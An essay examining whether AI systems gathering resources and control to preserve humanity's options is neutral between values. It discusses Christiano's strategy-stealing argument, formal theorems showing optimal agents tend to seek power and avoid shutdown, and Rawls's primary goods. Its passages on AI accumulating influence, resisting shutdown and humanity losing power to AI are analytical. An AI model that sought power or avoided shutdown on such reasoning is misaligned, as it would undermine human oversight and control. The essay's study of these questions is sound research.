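# Are resources neutral between values? The defence of keeping options open by gathering resources and control

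## What is the argument that gathering resources leaves values open?

Option preservation means acting now so that people can still choose among a wide range of futures later. Some proposals for the first transformative AI systems, those capable enough to change the course of civilisation, rest on this idea. The proposals call for first ensuring that humanity survives, stays in charge and has ample resources, and only then deciding what to use those resources for. Critics answer that an AI which collects money, computing power and influence to keep options open is doing what any power-seeker does, and that a world built around accumulation already suits some ideas of the good better than others. Defenders reply that resources and control help with nearly any aim, so securing them does little to determine which aim people should pursue.

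A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. For most people, the absence of suffering could be a final goal, but a bank balance could not. Resources are matter, energy, money, computing power and other means that have many uses. Control is the ability to decide what happens, including what others can do. Two groups can both gain energy, but if one gains control over the other, the other has less control. Reflection is the later process by which people examine, revise and settle their values. Some writers picture people doing this themselves over a long period, while others allow that an AI might predict where it would lead.

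### Safety first, values later

The case for postponing the choice of values is that people disagree about what is good for its own sake, many of them are unsure, and values that developers build into a very powerful system may be hard to remove. If the decision can wait, people can also use what they learn in the meantime.

Wilbin, introducing a recorded interview on AI safety, describes a research agenda that goes far in postponing the choice of values. Developers would train an AI with deference to human control as its only objective, without adding moral values or a goal of harmlessness. In practice they would reward models for being willing to shut themselves down or surrender power. The researcher behind the agenda thinks developers now do the reverse in nearly every training run, because whatever goal they have in mind, they also reward models for persisting, acquiring resources and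 avoiding shutdown. An AI trained under this plan would leave values open by deferring to the people in charge of it, and it would have no reason of its own to accumulate anything.

In other versions, the AI takes a more active role, gathering resources and control on behalf of people who are still deciding what future they want. Otherwise, these people may lose their say in the future if somebody else takes the resources first.

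The charge of power-seeking applies to this active version. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on how humanity might lose its position to AI systems, uses "power" to mean roughly flexible influence over the future. It describes the fear of an AI catastrophe as the fear that humanity, which has 100 per cent of the power today, might at some point lose roughly all of it to AI systems. By that definition, an AI that collects flexible influence for its users is collecting power for them, and defenders should admit this rather than use a gentler word.

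Critics can mean two different things by the charge, though. They may fear that the AI will keep what it gathers, which is a safety worry shared by people with very different values. Or they may object even if the AI hands everything over faithfully, because the gathering favours people whose values can absorb huge quantities of resources over those who think humanity should take less and leave more alone.

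A policy can be neutral in aim, meaning that its justification does not assume one view of the good is better than another, or neutral in effect, meaning that it does not help some views of the good more than others. A government can justify building a road through a remote valley without mentioning anybody's religion, but the road will still help traders more than hermits. Option preservation has a decent claim to be neutral in aim, since it starts from the idea that people have not yet settled what is good, but whether it is neutral in effect is disputed.

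To show that the effects are mild, defenders appeal to instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Writers on AI risk usually use this thesis to warn that if nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, harmless-looking goals can lead to dangerous behaviour. Defenders instead argue that if almost everyone has a reason to want resources, somebody who gathers them reveals little about their own final goals, and perhaps commits to little as well.

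### Flexible influence

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the clearest statement of the idea in the AI literature in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He asks whether humans could match the strategies of an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, in a competition over the long-run future. He introduces the term "flexible influence" for influence that humans can decide later how to use. He notes briefly that this flexibility matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run.

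Money in an unrestricted account, for example, can be spent on whatever its owner later decides is valuable. The same sum in an endowment that may only build cathedrals also gives influence over the future, perhaps just as much, but whoever set up the endowment has already chosen what the money is for.

Christiano's stock example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and can plan backwards from that goal. People with unsettled values have no such goal to plan from, but they can aim for flexible influence instead. In the comments under the post, Christiano says the assumption is only that anyone with a good plan for shaping the far future could rework it into a plan for gaining flexible influence.

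This argument rests on Christiano's view of how the far future gets decided. Crudely speaking, he writes, the outcome depends on how much influence different preferences have and on what is physically possible. He thinks present choices barely affect what is possible, because that depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Colonising space sooner would bring in more resources, but human decisions shift the date by decades, while astronomical events unfold over millions of millennia. So, extinction aside, the main thing people can change today is the relative influence of different preferences, and agents gain influence for their preferences largely by controlling resources.

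On that picture, undecided people can hold weight in reserve for whatever they later decide. This attractive view treats a preference and the weight behind it as separate, so that someone could increase the weight without changing the preference. It leaves open whether real people can become vastly richer and more powerful without coming to want different things.

Christiano had earlier described AI systems that serve their users' short-term preferences. Wei Dai, who questioned him in the comments, thought that such a system would lose to one that plans for the long term, because users make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. Christiano answered that he meant something like an order to earn the user money while leaving the user in charge of any company it starts and whatever that company earns, rather than an order to start a car company because car companies are profitable. He thought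 an even better order would be to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want."

The user who gives that last order never has to name a final goal. Christiano's earlier writings had illustrated the idea with much narrower wishes, such as putting an appointment on Tuesday's calendar or fixing a bug without causing new ones. Dai suspected that the term "short-term preferences" was vague enough for Christiano to use it narrowly when arguing that the AI was safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano replied that the narrow systems were steps in training, and that the AI people finally deploy would learn from a still smarter one. That smarter AI's estimates of which resources are worth having would reflect everything unaligned AIs know about the question.

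A user may want the AI to accumulate resources without knowing which ones will turn out to help. The user may not even be able to tell who is in control, so Christiano says that phrases like "remain in control" have to refer to what the user would count as control on reflection. This is a significant concession, because the plan was to gather resources first and leave reflection for later, yet the AI must estimate what the user would count as control before it starts gathering. Dai observed that the AI could get this wrong by learning a bad model of how the user reflects, or by starting from the wrong person's state of mind. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said that its failure to do so is the main way the project is likely to fail.

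Dai also asked Christiano whether the AI would search for a strategy that is instrumentally useful for a variety of long-term goals. Christiano answered that it would presumably search for a strategy that is good for its user, but that even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do no worse than the all-purpose strategy Dai described. Instrumental convergence is therefore the fallback in this design. Christiano added that one natural way to get users what they want is to reach a good position for influencing the world and then ask them. He also said the AI would pursue only the kinds of resources its user values, and would avoid any downside the user would consider serious.

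Dai worried that the user might overlook many kinds of resources, such as strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take a long time to develop. Christiano thought that the problem would correct itself, since a user who expected other agents' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather those. Dai replied by comparing the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player can know that the program is taking the better squares and still have no remedy except to let a program of his own choose every move. This reply seems fair, and it suggests that gathering resources as effectively as a rival can conflict with staying in control of the gathering, although the proposal promises both.

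### Is influence enough for a good outcome?

Dai asked whether capturing flexible influence would by itself lead to a good outcome. He first said that matching an unaligned AI's strategies is a sensible aim only if it is not too hard and people who do it get most of what they "really" want. Christiano explained that he had thought of the strategy-stealing assumption as a step in other arguments, for example to argue that a given AI would produce an OK outcome if the assumption held.

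Dai noticed a gap in that sentence. The assumption in the post goes only as far as humans holding a certain amount of flexible influence. Reaching an OK outcome requires a stronger assumption, that the universe and human values are such that holding this influence leads to one. Dai asked Christiano which assumption he meant and guessed that it was the stronger. He also proposed separate names for the two, since people, himself included, kept switching between them. His question has no reply on the Alignment Forum, where the exchange took place.

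Christiano comes closest to answering this in remarks elsewhere under the post. His phrase about influence "that I can use to get what I want" describes an opportunity that someone still has to use. In another comment he says he is worried about people who do not understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to mess it up. They might, for example, give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. That worry is hard to reconcile with a belief that capturing influence guarantees a good result.

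Dai described a case in which gathering resources first could be a mistake. Some highly consequential decisions may have to be made before a civilisation has used much computation. If so, people who spend that computation racing for resources lose something by postponing the decisions, however much they gather. The worry comes from speculative work on bargaining with agents in other worlds, where learning too much beforehand might weaken one's position. Lukas Finnveden replied that most of the computation in a race should be harmless. Working out better cooling for computer hardware teaches nobody anything about such bargains, and a civilisation can safely postpone the decisions as long as it learns nothing relevant in the meantime. A contest with other AI systems might make waiting unsafe, though, because bargaining with them could teach the civilisation something relevant.

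A defender of neutrality has to show only that the choice stays open, so it helps to keep Dai's two claims apart. People could gather enormous influence, remain entirely free to choose what to do with it, and choose badly. That would count against the proposal as a way of securing a good future, but it would not show that gathering the influence had favoured anyone's values.

### The defence in five premises

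The argument below is a reconstruction, because neither Christiano nor his commenters set this defence out as an argument with premises. It lists the premises that seem necessary to get from "resources are useful for almost any goal" to "gathering them leaves the choice of values open". The goals in question are those that people might plausibly endorse after reflection.

1. Usefulness: almost every goal in contention does better with more resources.
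2. Even benefit: no goal gains so much more than the rest that the balance between them shifts.
3. Harmless gathering: acquiring the resources does no serious harm by the standard of any of these goals.
4. Free disposal: people whose view gives them no use for the surplus can decline it without loss.
5. Independence: the gathering does not alter which values people later endorse on reflection.

Defenders normally state the premise of usefulness, and mathematicians have proved related theorems about power in simple models of decision-making. But usefulness alone does not show that gathering resources leaves values open. A subsidy on newsprint is useful to every newspaper, yet it favours thick ones because they use more paper. The argument therefore also needs the premise of even benefit, which rules out this kind of advantage, including any that arises because some goals are easier to compete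 for than others.

The premise that the gathering is harmless resembles Christiano's condition that the AI should avoid harm the user would consider serious. The premise is stronger, because neutrality requires the gathering to be harmless by everyone's standards, not just the user's. An AI could meet Christiano's condition and still close an option by destroying something that only a minority values.

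The word "almost" in the usefulness premise allows for people who do not want more, and free disposal is meant to cover their case. If they can turn down the surplus and end up where they would have been anyway, they are no worse off for others having wanted it.

Independence is easy to miss because the defence is worded as though values stay unchanged until someone needs them. Christiano is more careful. He regards some idealised process of reflection as the best available way to find out what a person really wants, but grants that any particular process could fail, for instance if his reflective self turned out to be selfish and opposed to what he values now. If the result of reflection can depend on how the reflection goes, it might also depend on how rich and powerful people were when they reflected.

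### Three views and one increase

To illustrate the premises, suppose that a policy of gathering raises R, the amount of resources humanity holds, from 20 to 200. On view A, an outcome is better the more resources there are to use, without limit. Someone might hold this view because they want as many flourishing lives as possible. On view B, resources matter up to 20, which is enough for everybody to have a decent life, and add nothing after that. On view C, the world gets worse as humanity takes more of it, and an outcome scores 30 minus R/10.

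| View | Value of an outcome | At R = 20 | At R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R | 20 | 200 |
| B | R, but never more than 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 30 − R/10 | 28 | 10 |

The scores can be compared only within a view, so it would be a mistake to add A's gain of 180 to C's loss of 18 and get a net benefit of 162. Multiplying all of C's scores by 100 would not change what C's adherents prefer in any situation, but their score would then fall from 2,800 to 1,000, and the same sum would give a net loss of 1,620. Under any such change of units, the policy still improves the outcome according to view A, makes no difference according to view B and worsens it according to view C.

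This is already a difficulty for the claim of usefulness, which holds here only for A. A defender can answer that the three views were chosen to produce this result, and that most views people take seriously resemble A over the relevant range. That may be true, but the table cannot show how common each kind of view is.

B's adherents gain nothing from the extra 180 units, so any damage the gathering does to things they value is enough to turn them against it. If it ruins something they rate at one point, their score drops from 20 to 19, while A's adherents would hardly notice the same loss. The assumption that gathering is harmless therefore has to hold quite strictly for people with modest aims.

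Gathering resources keeps the option open for C only if free disposal holds. If humanity can give up 180 units and return the world to its condition at R = 20, C's score returns to 28, so the option was never lost. The formula depends only on the final amount of resources, but some of C's adherents may hold a history-dependent value, which depends on how an outcome came about as well as on what the outcome is. If they object to humanity's having taken the resources in the first place, giving them back does not restore the score to 28.

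The example also keeps the three views fixed while R grows, which is justified only if independence holds. Suppose people would have settled on C if they had reflected at R = 20, but life at R = 200 leads them to settle on A. Looking back, they compare 200 with 20 and approve of the gathering, although by C the world went from 28 to 10. Their approval is sincere, but it is poor evidence that the gathering left the choice open, because they would not have approved if the gathering had not happened.

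## Do formal results show that resources help almost any goal?

Instrumental convergence entered the AI literature through Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on the basic drives of AI systems and Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper on the motives of superintelligent agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the means that these and later writers thought almost any agent would want: survival, preserving its present goals, resources, information, better thinking and open options. The arguments were informal. For example, a robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay alive, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead, and it has a similar reason to acquire electricity or spare parts.

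*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes and analyses Bostrom's definition, which contains two claims. The first is that having certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, which Bostrom infers from the first, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. The defence of option preservation needs only the first claim. But "a wide range" could mean 60 per cent of goals or all but a handful, and nobody can calculate a percentage before deciding what goals there are and how to count them.

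Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built an early formal model in 2015. As Tarsney describes it, the world consists of separate regions, and an agent decides how to divide its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how resources used at one step produce more at the next. This makes the model well suited to studying accumulation, but the modellers assumed, rather than showed, that resources yield more resources. Tarsney thinks results of this kind can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations.

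### States, rewards and permutations

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) used a more abstract model with no resources in it. An agent moves among a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an action that leads to its next state, possibly with an element of chance. Some states, of which shutdown is the usual example, lead only back to themselves, so an agent that enters one never leaves.

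A goal in this model is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. At each step, the agent receives the number for its current state as its reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the agent's patience by making a reward one step later count γ times as much. An optimal agent follows a plan that gives the largest discounted total reward.

Turner and colleagues then define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write V(s, γ) for the most reward that an agent can collect under some goal R if it starts in state s. Their measure takes the average over many possible goals, subtracts the reward for the state the agent is already in (which it can no longer affect), and rescales the result so that it stays finite for very patient agents:

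Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in shutdown collects the same random number forever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states collects the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4, and with a hundred it is 100/101, so by this measure extra options soon stop adding much.

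The formula captures flexible influence fairly well. It estimates how well an agent will do on average if the agent does not yet know its goal but will pursue it perfectly once it does. It also assumes that the same distribution of possible goals applies in every state, so reaching a powerful state does not change which goals the agent is likely to end up with.

But the average depends on which goals are included. If every goal in the pool rewards only being shut down, then shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore avoid choosing a pool. They take any reward function and consider all the reward functions made by reassigning its numbers among the states, a set they call its orbit. A move is best for "most" goals, in their sense, if in every orbit it is better than the alternative for at least as many reward functions as it is worse.

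In a small example, an agent has two moves. One leads to a single lasting state, *a*, and the other lets the agent choose among three lasting states, *b*, *c* and *d*. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and the four states are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to it in some order. There are 24 possible orders. In six of them *a* is worth 4, and in the other 18 the agent should take the move that offers three states. So if a strict ranking of the four states is picked at random, the top state is among those three with probability 3/4.

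The general proof works by swapping the numbers on *a* and *b*, which turns any goal that made *a* the best state into one that makes *b* the best. No two goals become the same goal after the swap, so the goals that favour the narrow move can't outnumber those that favour the wide one. One swap is enough to show that at least half of each orbit does no worse with the wide move. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli used several swaps at once to raise this bound to at least three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in a toy world like this one. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, which has a great many states, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

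These counts include ties, which weakens their support for the usefulness premise. For example, an agent that likes three of the four states equally can be given the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 0. In three of the four arrangements, *a* is one of the states it likes, so it gains nothing from the wider choice. The theorem still holds, because the wider choice is never worse. But the premise is that more resources are *better* for almost every goal, and for goals that are easy to satisfy, the theorem may show only that more resources are no worse.

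### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about options, whereas the defence is about resources. They conjecture, but have not proved, that very patient optimal agents will accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around. They also caution that their theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, whereas AI systems that learn are rarely optimal and mostly observe only part of their surroundings.

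The conjecture is plausible, since having money usually lets a person do more things. But keeping options open sometimes means leaving things alone. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase would remove options, so for most goals the robot should not break it straight away. If gathering resources destroys a forest or a language that nobody can bring back, the theorem applies to the loss as well as the gain, and somebody has to work out which is larger.

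Another of their results concerns when to gather resources. If an agent can go from one state to another and back, each in a single certain step, the two states differ in power by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So if people could acquire and return resources whenever they liked, a patient person without resources would have nearly as much power as a person with them, and would have no need to hurry. The case for gathering now therefore has to assume that the chance may pass, while free disposal assumes that people can always give the resources up. Both can be true, as with a rare painting that its owner can sell any day but may never manage to buy back, but together they are a more specific assumption about the world than "resources are useful".

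A move that leads to more power is not always better for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The move to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals. This is possible because power is an average over goals, so a state that is very valuable for a few goals can have more power even when another state is better for most.

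The definition also assumes that the agent knows how to use what it has. Any reader could pick a winning lottery ticket by some sequence of actions, but it would be odd to say that every reader has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second measure, based on the best plan the agent knows. They describe a choice between a place with two options that are easy to find and a place with three, two of which each depend on a single action out of an astronomical number. An optimal agent gets more power from the place with three options, while an agent that is still learning its way around gets more from the place with two. People who have not settled their values, and who are new to the technology an AI has collected for them, seem more like the agent that is still learning.

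### Goals that rank whole histories

These results assume that a goal gives each state a score and that the agent's total depends only on the states it visits. The count of goals that resources help changes if goals can be history-dependent, ranking whole sequences of events, including the agent's actions.

Suppose an agent chooses between two first moves, then between two actions at each of two later steps. Each first move begins four possible histories of action, making eight in all. If a goal is a random strict ranking of these eight histories, the top-ranked one is equally likely to begin with either move, so each move has a probability of 1/2 of being best. This holds even if one move leaves the agent much more powerful in the everyday sense.

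Much depends on the kind of goal, as an example with a lamp shows. The agent's first move either connects the lamp to two buttons or permanently cuts its wire. The agent then presses one of the buttons, and later presses either one again. Each time, the lamp shows red or green depending on the button, unless the agent has cut the wire, in which case the lamp stays dark.

| What the goal ranks | Possibilities if the wire is cut | Possibilities if it is intact | Probability that keeping the wire is best |
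|---|---|---|---|
| Final colour of the lamp | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Sequence of colours | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Sequence of button presses and colours | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With ten later presses instead of two, the middle figure rises to 1,024/1,025, while the others stay at 2/3 and 1/2. The lamp, the wire and the buttons are the same in all three cases, so whether keeping control has an overwhelming advantage, a moderate one or none depends on what goals are allowed to be about.

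The same argument works in any deterministic world where the agent has equally many actions at every step. Each history that follows one first move can be paired with a history that follows the other. Swapping the scores within each pair turns every goal that favours one move into a goal that favours the other, so equally many goals favour each move. An optimal agent with a random goal of this type would show no tendency to acquire anything, and its behaviour would look like random twitching.

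For history-dependent values, then, the theorems create no presumption that gathering resources helps. They don't show that it hurts either, since 1/2 is not a majority either way. A defender can fairly answer that nobody has random preferences over button presses. People who care how an outcome came about nearly always care about the outcome too, and that may well give them a use for resources. I think this answer is right but incomplete. It relies on what human values are like rather than on counting goals, and the defender would still have to show that the concern for outcomes outweighs any objection to the acquisition itself.

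Tarsney considers a related case, an agent that dislikes power-seeking in itself and so might refuse power that would serve its other goals. He suggests that observers who know nothing about an agent's basic preferences should think it as likely to be drawn to power-seeking as repelled by it. These possibilities would roughly cancel, so the instrumental reasons would make power-seeking more likely overall. This argument is reasonable for an unknown machine but less persuasive for human moral traditions, because we can look up their views on acquisition.

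### Random desires and wider choices

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more sceptical result in *Instrumental Divergence*, without assuming rewards or states. Gallow considers an agent with random desires about a finite number of ways the world might be. On average, the agent desires each world equally. Its desire for any one world is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it, and is independent of its desires for the others. Under these assumptions, for any two acts, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer the first to the second as the reverse. In a single choice between taking resources and leaving them, it is therefore equally likely to prefer either.

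Gallow does find some biases. When there are several acts to choose from, the agent leans towards those that leave less to chance, because an act with many possible results gets a weighted average of their scores, which is seldom the highest score available. The agent also leans towards acts that give it more choices later, and towards keeping its present desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by Southan, Ward and Semler, denies that instrumental rationality requires keeping them. Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources. If resources help an agent with random desires, they do so by giving it more choices later, and whether they do that depends on the particular world and resources.

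Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis, and tries to say exactly when wider choices help. His agent faces a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes. The agent's goal is a utility function, which scores the outcomes, and the agent maximises its expected score. Tarsney defines a random goal as one drawn from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no pattern of scores in advance, and gives probability zero to indifference between all the outcomes. At each point in the tree the agent has access to certain lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the outcomes, and a position gives more power the more lotteries it offers.

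| How the stronger position compares with the weaker | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some others | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |
| It also leaves room to improve on each lottery in every direction | Almost certainly chooses the stronger position |
| It offers all the same lotteries and others, but only after a relabelling of the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger position |
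| It leaves room in every direction, but only after a relabelling | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |

The near-certainty in the second row has a simple proof. An agent in the stronger position can start from the best lottery in the weaker position and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This is an improvement for any agent that is not indifferent to everything. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power might widen an agent's choices in this way. The result is the best formal support for the usefulness premise, because it covers practically every goal, not just a majority.

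However, this support depends on the assumption that general-purpose resources help with every end, which Tarsney admits "involves quite a bit of idealization". That assumption is very close to the premise the defence was meant to prove. Tarsney also says that most real choices involve trade-offs, so one position will rarely include everything another offers. For example, pursuing power may rule out a quiet, private life. Inclusion is even harder when values depend on history, because someone who has taken resources can't reach an outcome in which nobody ever took them, however much power they have.

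Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. His proof compares two positions, which can be illustrated with four outcomes. The cautious position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The ambitious position lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one scores 1 in the cautious position and 5/6 in the ambitious one. An agent that is happy with only one outcome scores 1/3 in the cautious position and 1/2 in the ambitious one. The more useful position therefore depends on whether goals are mostly easy or hard to satisfy, which the three conditions don't settle. Protection against disasters and the capacity for grand projects are different goods, and people have no neutral scale of power for deciding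 how much of each to gather.

The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In his model, no position can be better for any goal. An AI that could secure near-absolute power for humanity would come closest to satisfying the usefulness premise, but it would also be the AI that critics of power-seeking fear most. Tarsney expects the thesis to be much less predictive in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody has a realistic chance of getting close to absolute power.

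### What helps a goal and what agents pursue

Thorstad calls Bostrom's two claims goal realisation and goal pursuit, and argues that even a good theorem about the first would not show that AI systems will seize power. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

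The neutrality defence avoids this objection because it doesn't predict what agents will do, but Thorstad's example still matters to it. The money would serve some of his goals, while robbing the bank would conflict with others. So even if resources help with each goal in a list, gathering them may not help a person who holds all those goals. Whether gathering resources serves a view depends on all the view's values, including those that bear on how the resources are gathered.

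Even the weaker claim needs an account of what it means to help a goal. Sharadin (2024) argues that Bostrom's reasoning requires a theory of what it is to promote a goal, and considers two kinds, one that defines promotion as raising a probability and one that treats it as a matter of fit. He concludes that both kinds undermine the frightening conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence. His target is the argument for catastrophe, but defenders of neutrality need such a theory too. Defining promotion as raising the chance of success makes more sense for a goal like curing a disease than for a commitment to live humbly.

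Thorstad tests the counting itself by replacing the single shutdown state in Turner's toy world with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely among harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available outside, so by Turner's theorem entering is best for most reward functions. In the small case above, splitting *a* into six kinds of sheep-counting would reduce the probability that the other move is best from 3/4 to 1/3.

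Thorstad offers Turner and colleagues two replies. They can accept the result, but then engineers could deal with the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second reply, but it makes the number of states a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

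Defenders of option preservation face the same problem when they compare futures. They may count staying on Earth as one option and list many projects for the galaxy, but somebody who cares about the countless languages, religions and ways of running a village possible on Earth would list those separately. The defender's best answer is that people with a galaxy could live in the same villages. This argument from inclusion works however anyone divides up the states, but it depends on free disposal, because the villages have to be just as good after humanity acquires the galaxy.

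Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions in an orbit may be far more likely than others to occur in practice, and that designers try to specify good ones. Thorstad develops this point with an example in which he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady cross the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the values describes someone who would rather rob her, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of permutations that favour crime without making him more dangerous.

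Thorstad uses this to reassure people about AI systems that have learned from reasonably good training. But it weakens the neutrality defence, because it removes the support that the permutations seemed to provide. The values that people might endorse after reflection are a small group, closely related through shared biology and history. Resources could help all of them even if they did not help most random goals. These values could also all fall among the six rankings out of 24 that put *a* first, in which case the other 18 would be irrelevant.

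## If resources help every view, are they neutral between views?

Even if resources help every view that people might endorse after reflection, they may help some views much more than others. The premise of even benefit is that they do not. Political philosophers were arguing about a similar premise decades before AI researchers needed it, because John Rawls had built a theory of justice on goods that he thought everybody could use. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) called these primary goods and counted rights, opportunities, income and wealth among them.

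### Choosing without knowing what one values

Rawls wanted fair principles for sharing the benefits of living together. He could have let people bargain and accepted whatever they all agreed to, but the outcome would have depended on the money and negotiating skill each person started with. Kis (2002) explains in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that rational people could agree to almost any arrangement, given suitable starting positions. Rawls rejected this approach, writing that "To each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice."

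Rawls therefore imagined people choosing principles from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but they don't know their class, sex, race or talents, or even what they value. Kis suspects that Rawls hid people's values from them because a majority that knew its strength could push through principles that suit its way of life. Everybody behind the veil has the same information and the same reasons, so one person picked at random can choose for all.

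That person still needs something to ask for. Rawls proposed primary goods, which he thought a rational person would want whatever her plans were, and would want more of rather than less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists them as rights, liberties, opportunities, money, the powers that come with official positions, and the social bases of self-respect, which are the features of institutions that give people confidence that others respect them and that their plans are worth pursuing. Rawls accepted that once the veil lifted, some people might find they did not want more of these goods, perhaps for religious reasons. He thought they would lose nothing, because nobody would force them to accept the extra.

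Christiano's user asks an AI for flexible influence because she can't yet name a final goal, much as the person behind the veil asks for means because they don't know their ends.

Rawls said he placed no restriction on people's values except that they form rational long-term plans. Kis argues that the theory needs a much stronger assumption, namely that no real person holds a value that conflicts with having more primary goods and outweighs it. If some people do hold such values, the person behind the veil of ignorance can't know whether asking for more primary goods is in her interest, because she might be one of them.

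### The socialist and the commune

Critics soon described people of this kind. Michael Teitelman published *The Limits of Individualism* in 1972, and papers by Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel followed in 1973. Schwartz imagined someone who helps choose the principles on the assumption that she wants more wealth, then discovers that she is a socialist. According to Piper's summary in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, the principles would contribute to a society based on wanting more wealth, which a socialist could not accept. She can turn down a larger income, but she still has to live in a society where everyone else is pursuing one.

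Nagel's objection applies even to people who want more money. Primary goods help individuals carry out their own plans, but they are less useful to people who think a good life requires a particular kind of society. A painter with extra income can buy more canvas. Someone who believes that villagers should own their land in common can use extra income too, but she also needs neighbours who share her belief, and money can't provide them. The usefulness premise holds for both people, but the same amount of money helps the painter much more.

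Kis compares two societies that protect the same basic rights. One relies on private property, markets and associations that people join and leave as they like. In the other, people have overlapping claims to property, owe open-ended duties to particular relatives and neighbours, and belong to groups they were born into. Rawls's list of primary goods favours the first society, partly because markets tend to produce more income and partly because Rawls thought people get much of their self-respect from associations they choose. Supporters of the second society think self-respect should come from belonging and tradition. They therefore disagree with Rawls about what one of the primary goods is, and supplying more of that good cannot settle the disagreement.

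According to Piper, these critics all assume that the people behind the veil are continuing persons, who will later live in the society they have chosen and may regret the choice. Rawls can reply that the veil is only a thought experiment for working out what justice requires, so nobody ever leaves it and discovers that she is a socialist. Defenders of option preservation can't give this reply, because if an AI gathers resources for humanity, real people, including some socialists, will live in the world that results.

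### Wealth as a flexible asset

Allen Buchanan's defence of Rawls, from the mid-1970s, comes closest to the argument for option preservation. Buchanan argued that a rational person treats her idea of the good life like a scientific theory, which could turn out to be wrong. She will want freedom of speech because it helps her find out whether it is wrong, and wealth because she can use it to pursue whatever idea of the good life she comes to hold.

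Kis replies with the example of an ascetic who believes that, with so much misery in the world, the only life worth living is one of hard work in which she gives away everything beyond bare subsistence. She admits she might become a hedonist one day. But if she starts saving for that day, she stops living by the view she holds now. For her, saving is as much an ethical decision as giving, and she has no neutral option.

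This seems right about people with firm convictions but less convincing about people who are unsure. Someone who thinks the ascetic view has a 60 per cent chance of being correct can keep part of her income without betraying her beliefs, and option preservation is meant for people like her. However, humanity includes many people as committed as the ascetic, and a common policy of saving would overrule them even if many others are unsure.

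An AI that gathers influence has to decide how much effort to put into acquiring computing power, farmland, legal authority or public goodwill, and any mix will suit some plans better than others. A defender could try to imagine a resource so flexible that nobody would object to it, such as the philosopher Bruce Ackerman's manna, which people can divide without limit and turn into any physical object they want. "Flexible influence" can sound like such a resource, but manna fits every plan equally well only by definition.

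Kis also notices that manna would undo an important part of Rawls's theory, the strict priority of basic liberties over wealth. Under that priority, a society may not give up freedom of speech for higher incomes. If people cared only about the amount of manna, they would accept any such trade that increased it. An AI instructed only to maximise its users' flexible influence would have the same defect, and its designers would have to protect liberties with a separate rule.

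### What Rawls conceded

Rawls answered his critics in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975). He distinguished the imaginary people behind the veil of ignorance, who want more primary goods, from the citizens of the society they design, who need not be acquisitive. He also argued that just institutions give different ways of life a fair chance to establish themselves. If a way of life can't attract followers under equal freedom and mutual toleration, he doubted that we should regret its disappearance.

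Will Kymlicka defended Rawls along similar lines in 1989. Socialists who can't persuade others to join them will struggle to find the resources for a socialist community. Kymlicka thought this difficulty comes from judgements that other people have freely made, so it does not show a bias in the primary goods.

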